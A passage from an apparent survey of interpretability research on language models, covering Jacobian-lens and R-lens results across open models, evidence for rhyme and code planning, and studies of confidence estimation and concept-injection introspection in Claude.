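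However, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan". The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later words, and Nanda attributes most of its measured advantage to this. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although they seemed to give clearer readings in earlier layers.

### Results on Qwen 3.6 27B

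Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, using 25 texts of 128 tokens.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less distinct, with two or three overlapping blocks in the middle |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
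| English concepts behind foreign-language prompts | Replicated, both for reading and for swaps |
| Correct spelling behind a typo | Replicated |
| Unnamed concept behind a short passage | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Not replicated |

The most important partial failure was on two-step questions. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which is the main evidence that the model works in steps. Qwen showed no such order. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by a general "capital city" direction. A model could then add "French" and "capital" to get "Paris" without identifying France first. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic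 could be due to mistakes in the experiments or to Qwen being a weaker model.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied the same Qwen model and counted how often words were active in the J-space across layers and positions. They separated words that appeared in the conversation ("spoken") from related words that never did ("unspoken"). For a question about what the largest land animal eats, unspoken words were absent below 31% depth. Between 38% and 75% depth, they were active 42 times, compared with 326 for spoken words. From about 86% depth on, the counts were 37 and 112, so the unspoken share rose. For a prompt about a sport, unspoken words were active 123 times in the middle layers but never in the last eight, where spoken words were still active 116 times. The start of the middle block thus matches the Claude results well, but the output replaced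 unspoken content in only one of these two examples.

In a result the Claude paper had not reported, Nanda's group found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean" appeared in the readout for ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen more often missed the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The tokens may represent a decision to work out the meaning of a text, or just confusion about it. The evidence is preliminary because the group chose prompts where the tokens were prominent, and simply removing the tokens' directions had little effect.

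### The failure on GPT-2

An independent test on two much older models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, had the opposite result. For 60 new prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction for the next token. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the token stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands in early layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses practically tied at the remaining layer.

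The choice of metric explains part of this. The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's output, and the GPT-2 test didn't look for the unstated steps that this lens is best at finding. A second metric, the probability of the words one to five tokens ahead, is closer to the lens's purpose. The Jacobian lens also did worse on this metric, by about 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 Small at 75% depth. But the metric rewards accurate probabilities for exact words, which the lens isn't designed to provide.

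Word frequency doesn't explain the gap. At the final step, both lenses add the same token-specific constant to each token's score, and this constant is higher for common tokens (a correlation of 0.66 with log frequency). Without it, the median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

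The last figure is suspicious, though. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a lens that found no information should give the right token a median rank of about 25,000. A rank near 41,000 suggests that something systematically pushes the right token down.

A few dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream take extremely large values, and these probably distort the average. Excluding the first 32 positions, where vectors are often oversized, improved the lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. Nanda's group skipped the first four positions for this reason, and Wang and Reid skipped 16. The improved lens still did far worse than the logit lens. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so a better lens had less to correct.

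Small size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. An interactive tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, fits the lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, where it decodes middle layers that the logit lens can't. Size may still contribute, since that model is more than twice as large as GPT-2 Medium, and the Jacobian lens's deficit on later words was smaller in GPT-2 Medium (5.0 to 7.3 nats) than in GPT-2 Small. The metric and the peculiarities of GPT-2 probably account for most of the failure, but confirming this would require a test with hidden intermediate steps on both kinds of model.

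### Comparing open models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared the J-lens vectors of 23 open language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much the words that lie close together in one model also lie close together in another, using 1,456 words. The score is near 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for identical ones. Pairs of models from different families averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 at 87% depth.

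The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64. The lens becomes the unembedding at the last layer, so agreement must fall back to that level there. The models are therefore more alike in how late-layer directions lead to words than in the output vectors themselves. Agreement rose steadily with depth and did not jump near 38%, so it doesn't mark a clear start of a middle block. It also rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, which is another reason to be careful about generalizing from GPT-2.

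They then tested whether a vector from one model works in another. Using 6,000 words, they fitted a rotation that maps one model's J-lens vectors onto another's, and tested it on 300 other words. The rotated vectors steered the second model 92% as well as vectors from the best unrestricted linear map. They also took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and added it to the image vectors in Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen then answered "elephant" when shown a photo of a dog. These edits show that different models respond to similarly arranged directions, but they don't show that the models normally use those directions as a working memory.

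Elie Bakouch's follow-up, *J-space, open models*, tests the idea of memory more directly. Bakouch is not a specialist in the field, and an AI agent called Fable suggested some of the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. The results therefore deserve more independent checking than usual.

In six models, Fable calculated the effect of a small nudge to the residual stream separately for each distance, rather than averaging over all later positions. At most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3 to 6% did from the deepest layers. In every model, this share dropped sharply about 60 to 70% of the way through the layers. Haim and McNamee found that edits at the output position begin to work at a similar depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half have little effect on later positions.

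If the middle layers hold thoughts in mind, a nudge there should keep its influence longer than a nudge elsewhere. By this measure, the middle layers don't stand out. Nudges to early layers faded more slowly, perhaps because more attention layers remained to pass them on. Middle-layer nudges seemed to last in texts of 128 tokens, where, in one Qwen model, they still had 56% as much effect after 96 tokens as after 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens, that figure was 26%, and the effect kept declining with distance.

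### What the lens is bound to find

Ostrow and colleagues' theory helps to separate the properties of models from those of the lens. Averaging favors directions whose effects grow across layers, stay steady across positions and agree across contexts. Effects can disagree across contexts when, for example, the instruction "today is opposite day" changes how a model has to process many features. The effects of those features with and without the instruction then partly cancel in the average.

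To test the theory, they generated artificial sequences from three hidden states, each moving around a ring of values, and trained small two-layer transformers to predict the sequences. This let them calculate in advance which state the lens should rank first. When the states differed in how likely they were to persist from one step to the next (80, 90 or 95%), the lens ranked the most persistent one first in every training run. When the states moved at different speeds, it ranked the slowest first in all runs at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Varying how much a state's meaning depended on context gave noisier results.

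These small networks track a few hidden variables and have nothing like a stream of thoughts, but the lens finds consistent content in them that changes slowly. Finding such content in Claude is therefore weak evidence for a special store. The persistence of words in the middle block partly reflects the kind of content the lens detects. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space is a global workspace. They measured real models at only one depth, using one dataset.

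The theory also suggests ways to look for what the lens misses. If a direction's effect alternates between +1 and −1 from one token to the next, the ordinary average is zero, but multiplying every second value by −1 before averaging gives 1. Ostrow and colleagues generalized this into a family of lenses tuned to different rates of change. In the artificial task, these lenses found the faster-changing states, and in language models they might reveal grammatical information that changes with every word.

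Swaps and ablations provide better evidence for the working-memory claim, but a strong J-space effect in some tasks doesn't show that all decisions happen there. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the J-space made no difference. The model's acceptance rate was 46.7% before any edit. When the researchers swapped only the J-space component of the activation, the rate stayed between 45.0 and 46.7%, whether they used 5 or 200 J-lens vectors. When they swapped only the rest of the activation, the rate fell to zero. A random edit of the same size outside the J-space lowered it only to 35%, so general damage can't explain the fall to zero. In Gurnee and colleagues' two-step questions, by contrast, the J-space component accounted for most of the effect.

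### Models that reuse their layers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before they predict a token, so researchers can use them to test whether content that stays readable is really stored. Wang and Reid examined two, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole 48-layer stack four times and is trained to predict well at the end of each loop. Huginn, in which Lu and colleagues had found little sign of step-by-step arithmetic, repeated its four-layer core 16 times in these tests. It receives the encoded input again at every repetition and is trained only on its final prediction.

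For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", Ouro's middle layers showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. The average Jacobian could carry "Italy" from the middle layers to the end of a loop, but it could not carry the concept from one loop's middle layers to the next's, even though both contained it. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and that the next loop reconstructs the concept from this form. An edit had a lasting effect only if it covered all the remaining loops, because an unedited loop tended to restore the original content.

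Huginn evidently recomputes its answer at each repetition rather than storing it. When it was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third repetition through the last. But when the researchers cut off the repeated input halfway through, the median rank of the right answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon reached chance level. When they replaced the input with that of another prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even if they made the change after three-quarters of the repetitions. Ordinary transformers could do something similar by rereading earlier positions through attention, so a word that stays in the readout across many layers isn't necessarily stored.

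The study also found a problem with comparing readouts at different depths. With the first set of lenses, concepts seemed to accumulate over Huginn's repetitions. When every layer had a lens aimed at a nearby target, the number of active concepts stayed roughly constant until the final layers. In a standard transformer, the lens is always aimed at the end of the model, so the early layers are furthest from its target. This difference in distance could account for part of the apparent increase in content with depth.

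### Reading the early layers better

The R-lens addresses this weakness. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes the nonsense words in early readouts to errors that build up as the calculation works backwards from the final layer. The R-lens modifies only this backward calculation and leaves the model's output unchanged.

1. It treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant.
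2. It treats the nonlinear part of each neuron's gate as a constant factor.
3. Where a neuron multiplies two numbers, it splits the credit between them. If the numbers are 3 and 4, an ordinary gradient credits each with the full product of 12, for a total of 24. The R-lens credits each with 6.

For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the second layer, and the Jacobian lens showed it at the fourteenth. On "Jordan" in the sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at the fourth layer instead of the twentieth. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

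The developers also removed the direction for the unstated step in 30 two-step questions, at the second-to-last token of the prompt. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens's directions lowered accuracy more than removing those from the Jacobian lens or the logit lens, including when they edited only the first half of the layers. They didn't remove random directions for comparison, so general damage to the model could account for some of the drop.

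Given these results, the first third of a model probably contains some content that a lens could decode into words. That content may be simpler than what appears later, since getting from "sushi" to "Japan" requires only a familiar association. The results also weaken the case for fixed blocks of layers. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the R-lens gave two or three blocks where the Jacobian lens gave four or five, so the number of blocks depends partly on the lens.

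Another improvement is to average more selectively. Yan and colleagues found that the lens worked significantly better when they used only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, is also selective. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out meaningless tokens.

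The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original Jacobian lens or the R-lens. Unlike the original, it requires training, so its better results may partly reflect what its developers chose to reward.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched lenses for eight models. It also provides a template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, which handles multi-word concepts by ranking whole phrases such as "ice cream".

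### The comparison with the brain

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain's global workspace, assess the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call information conscious, in a functional sense, when it becomes available throughout a system for report, reasoning and flexible control. They see a close counterpart in the J-space, along with early signs of a second function, self-monitoring. But they note that experiments have not fully established that content enters the J-space all at once or not at all, as it does in the brain's workspace, and that Claude has no self-sustaining activity, no body and no lasting memory of events. Following their suggestion, Anthropic tested whether Claude could predict the last word of a sequence from the first.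 In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired this only when other words came in between, much as people need conscious access to link events across a gap. Whether Claude has subjective experience is a separate question from these functional ones. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to disappear once science has explained the functions in enough detail. That expectation is a philosophical position that the experiments don't test, and Nanda writes that the paper did little to change their own uncertainty about consciousness in models.

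## Where planned future words are represented

Rhyme planning was one of the Claude results that Nanda's group could not reproduce in Qwen 3.6 27B. Other researchers have looked for planning in many open models, with mixed results. They disagree partly because they define planning differently.

### Two tests for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model plans only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also makes the model choose earlier words that lead up to the later one.

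Suppose a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It passes the first test if it already represents "accountant" at the word "is", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "accountant". It passes the second if the representation also caused it to write "an" rather than "a".

Many representations pass only the first test. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it could predict "is" without that information. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its later numbers, even though the model doesn't need to plan them. The breadcrumbs described earlier, which help with the present token and also happen to help with later ones, aren't planning either.

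### Reading several words ahead

Early work examined only whether future words could be read from a model's activations. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the next four tokens could be recovered from the residual stream at a single position in GPT-J. One method was to train linear maps from this vector to the later outputs. Another was to paste the vector into an unrelated prompt, either an ordinary phrase or ten vectors trained to bring out the information, and see how the model continued.

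The table gives the accuracy *Future Lens* reports for each method at its best layer. *Future Lens* tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Pasted into ordinary prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to the final layer's vector | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
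| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

With the trained prompt, accuracy was highest at 50% depth for the second token and at the last layer for the next token. A baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs got the second token right 20.1% of the time.

The pasting methods seem to work about as well for the fourth token as for the second, but the model also received the three tokens before the fourth, which made the fourth easier to predict. The linear maps received only the one vector, and their accuracy fell by almost half between the second token and the fourth.

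Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three open models processing ordinary text. The probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. So in ordinary text, a single position contains little linearly readable information about words that far ahead.

### How training produces information for later words

Even when a model represents information about future words, it may not have learned that information because it helps predict those words later. Rofin and colleagues split the training signal for a feature at a given layer and position into a direct part from the loss on the next token, a pre-cached part from the losses on later tokens, and a shared part that arises because all positions use the same weights. These parts sum to the full gradient, which determines how training changes the weights.

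Pre-caching is essential in one artificial task, where each sequence begins with random tokens and continues with the tokens that most often followed "A" among them. At a random token, knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help to predict the next one, but the model needs this information later to predict the second part. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached signal, two-layer models could not learn the task.

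They also retrained their Othello model on the same data in the same order and measured how much each signal pushed it towards its final representation of the board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the shared signal contributed most (a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9, in the study's units). The pre-cached signal contributed less (0.6 to 3.1), and the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero. Most of what the model represented about these squares was therefore a by-product of computations useful elsewhere in the game.

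Wu, Morris and Levine's experiments with small models suggest that preparing for later words helps only a little on ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason. During pretraining, the model always sees the correct preceding text. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so predicting "accountant" is no harder. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favors planning more strongly, because the model then has to continue from the words it generated.

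### The rabbit at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku that passed both tests. They used transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the rhyming word and removed "like", which had set up the comparison with an animal.

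The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, adding "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One attempt with "rabbit" ended in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent the animal as well as the exact word.

### Rhymes in open models

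In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token in one layer. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words rhyming with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

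To test whether the wording of the second line led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Most did about as well on steered lines as on normal ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan.

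That conclusion depends on what counts as representing a future word. In most models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, typically in lower layers. An edit there may have much the same effect as replacing "wing" with "light" in the prompt. The model could then look up the sound when it predicts the rhyming word, without having chosen a rhyme in advance.

The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If an edit there changes the rhyme, the model must be using something stored at that position. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

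Ma and Rui used a different edit to test 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They replaced the activations at one position with those from a first line that ended in a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme. These are the results for four of the larger models when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
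|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at about 48% depth. When single layers were edited, edits at the last word worked only before this depth, where edits at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 53% depth, with 63% of lines taking the new rhyme. Five attention heads, at 45% and 48% depth, carry most of this information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what they had copied from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far larger than the uncertainty.

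In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word after it. But in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, so the probes alone would have been misleading. These models apparently copy information about the rhyme to the line break but retrieve it from the last word before the break when producing the rhyme. That may also be why Nanda's group found no rhyme planning in Qwen 3.6 27B, although that is a newer model.

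Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui don't know which difference in architecture or training is responsible.

Even the two Gemma models seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer them towards "night" or "light", which rhyme. On the prompt they report, this changed the target word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a different rhyme was more effective.

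### Do the earlier words adapt?

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the lines written with this edit led to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the models did forward planning but little backward planning.

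Maar and colleagues found some adaptation in all their models, including Qwen3, and the different tests may explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept the edit on when they compared the two versions of the line. The edit already favored the new rhyme, which could hide a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording could point to the rhyme. Qwen3 models probably adapt their wording a little, but much less than the Claude examples suggest.

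The features that Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen3 models also suggest that the rhyme affects the second line late. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. In a few couplets, features for a particular word were active in Qwen3 14B shortly before it wrote that word. When the researchers activated such features in children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases such as "in the night". This looks like planning a few words ahead rather than a whole line.

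### Planning one word ahead, and in code

Smaller models plan more successfully over short distances than over long ones. Hanna and Ameisen tested prompts like the one about financial records, where the model must choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

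Removing features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", made the models less likely to predict "an". Multiplying the features' strength by five made models with 4 and 8 billion parameters much more likely to predict "an" on prompts they had got wrong. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article.

The direction for "accountant" might overlap with the unembedding vector for "an", which would raise the score of "an" without any planning. A control experiment tested for this by repeating the edits with all other features frozen, and the effects became much weaker. The noun's representation therefore promotes the right article largely through other features.

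Maar and colleagues tried a similar test with verbs on Gemma 3 27B. They asked it how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and started the answer with "Now there". Steering the model towards the answer "1" at the question mark made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the singular verb alone didn't cause the wrong number. These results are for a single prompt, and steering changed the number much less often across the whole dataset.

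Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning over variable distances in Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as part of a plan if the logit lens linked it to a future token and if suppressing it removed that token from the output and changed the words before it, starting with the next token. On the carrot couplet, no feature met both criteria. The model ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to produce that word.

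The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues analyzed 60 tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve, and found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear result in 36. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. It represented "1" before writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed.

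Some of these 13 cases may be false positives. In two of the examples, the earliest planning feature was in the first layer, where the logit lens is least reliable, and one of those features was active at the word "find" in the task description. Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs but acknowledge that some features had several meanings. Suppressing such a feature can change the program for reasons unrelated to the supposed plan.

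The base version of the model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it represented both the right next step and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one corrected the answer. Instruction tuning seems to help the model choose between plans it could already form. Maar and colleagues also measured more planning in instruction-tuned models and in larger ones.

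### Why the next-token probabilities need not show the plan

Plans are stored most clearly at the line break, in layers around the middle of the model. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature at 48% depth that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after a first line ending in that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is complete.

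Two attention heads, at 71% and 74% depth, retrieve the rhyme while the model writes the second line. They attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In four examples, replacing only these heads' outputs with their outputs under steering reproduced 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations.

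These heads read from the line break before the final layers, so the plan must already be represented there. The final layers can then help predict the first word of the new line without erasing information that later positions need.

At the line break, "light" should also have a low probability, because the next word should be something like "And" or "Soaring". The plan affects the next-token distribution only where some next words lead to the rhyme better than others. In one example from Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues steered a couplet from words rhyming with "see" to words rhyming with "night". After the first word, "Now", the most likely next word changed from "it" to "all", but the KL divergence between the normal and steered distributions did not exceed 1 nat until a comma later in the line.

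## Where models represent their own state and behaviour

Some representations in the middle and later layers seem to be about the model itself, rather than about text it is going to write, such as a planned rhyme. Researchers often call this self-monitoring, but the term covers at least three abilities a model might have: estimating whether its answer is right, detecting that something has altered its activations, and evaluating its own behaviour, for example by detecting that an answer is out of character. A model could have one of these abilities without the others. For instance, it could estimate its accuracy from how obscure a question looks, without any access to its own activations.

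### Estimating whether an answer is right

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then trained classifiers to predict which answers were correct. One classifier used the entropy of the logit-lens readout at every layer, along with several measures of how strongly each readout favored the token the model went on to produce. Another used the residual stream at the first token of the answer, from whichever layer worked best. For comparison, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

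The table gives the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | TriviaQA: stated confidence | TriviaQA: lens readouts | TriviaQA: residual stream | MMLU: stated confidence | MMLU: lens readouts | MMLU: residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
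| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The lens readouts beat stated confidence in every case, though only barely for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The paper's headline figure, about 75% accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones, is less impressive than these scores, because always giving the more common verdict on TriviaQA would score 57 to 74%, depending on the model.

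It is less clear whether the intermediate layers are more informative than the output probabilities. In all six models, the most useful features on TriviaQA were the entropy of the output distribution and the probability of the chosen token, both from the final layer. Yet a classifier that used every layer except the final one outperformed one that used only the final layer. That comparison favors the intermediate layers because they give the classifier dozens of readouts instead of one. It suggests that they contain some additional information, but not that any single layer is more informative than the output.

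The layers that best predict whether an answer will be correct depend on the method. Classifiers trained on the residual stream improved towards the later layers, while lens readouts from early layers predicted correctness about as well as those from late ones. An early layer is unlikely to contain a finished answer, so predictions from early layers may depend on how difficult or unusual the question is. The amount by which each MLP changes the lens readout predicted correctness fairly well on TriviaQA (0.72 to 0.77) but hardly at all on MMLU (0.54 to 0.56). There is evidently no single signal for knowing an answer that works for every kind of question.

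Models' self-reports also omit differences that their activations reflect. Liu and colleagues gave four of the models a document containing the right answer, or the same document with wrong answers substituted. Stated confidence was higher with the correct document in only about 20% of cases, while a score calculated from attention, MLP activity and the final layer was higher in 79%. The 20% is below chance, probably because the stated confidence is often the same for both documents, which counts as a failure.

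Training can improve a model's estimates of whether it will answer correctly, but it doesn't always teach the model to track its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to make this estimate before answering multiple-choice questions. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how concentrated their answer probabilities were on one option. A model that assigns 95% probability to "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would therefore report high confidence in a wrong answer. The ability to track this concentration appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, whereas the ability to track accuracy appeared later and didn't carry over. The trained estimates probably provide little information beyond the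 output probabilities on unfamiliar subjects.

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Even for people, some philosophers link introspection closely to consciousness and others consider it an illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that an AI model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks from its next-token distribution. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but failed this test. Most of the models in *LLM Microscope* would probably fail it too, since a simple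 classifier judged their answers better than they did, although the classifier first needed thousands of labeled examples.

### Injecting a concept

When asked about its internal states, a model can give a convincing description without drawing on those states, because its training data is full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating a known internal state and checking whether the model reports it. The main experiment tested nine Claude models in four steps.

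1. Record the residual stream just before the model responds to a request such as "Tell me about constellations", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector v for "constellations".
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. At one layer, replace the stream h with h + αv, from just before the question until the end of the response. The number α sets the strength.
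4. Have another model judge the response. It counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and makes the report before mentioning the concept.

The order matters in the last step because a model that has already written "constellations" for no reason could infer from its own words that something is wrong.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, no production model claimed to detect a thought, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Models without post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) did too, and none of these models named injected concepts more often than they gave false alarms.

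In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at about 67% depth. In other models, the peak was usually in the second half of the layers and often less sharp. Lindsey extracted and injected each vector at the same layer, so the peak depends both on where the model represents a concept well and on where later layers can still respond to it. When the injection was at a later layer, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported it only after the concept had appeared in its response. In one case it denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. This fits the earlier evidence that late layers mostly affect the word the model is about to produce.

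The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones took over its response. With a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. It was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. Injecting the same vectors didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no", so the injections weren't simply making it say "yes" to anything. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it would be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials. When Lindsey injected a concept over an unrelated sentence, the models could name the concept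 at above-chance rates and still copy the sentence, so they weren't simply mistaking the concept for a word in the text.

The result depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept. Lindsey also regards one requirement for introspection as unproven, namely that the model represents the fact that it is having a thought about constellations and isn't just more likely to say the word. A yes-or-no question makes this simpler explanation less likely, but the experiment doesn't identify such a representation.

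### What carries the report

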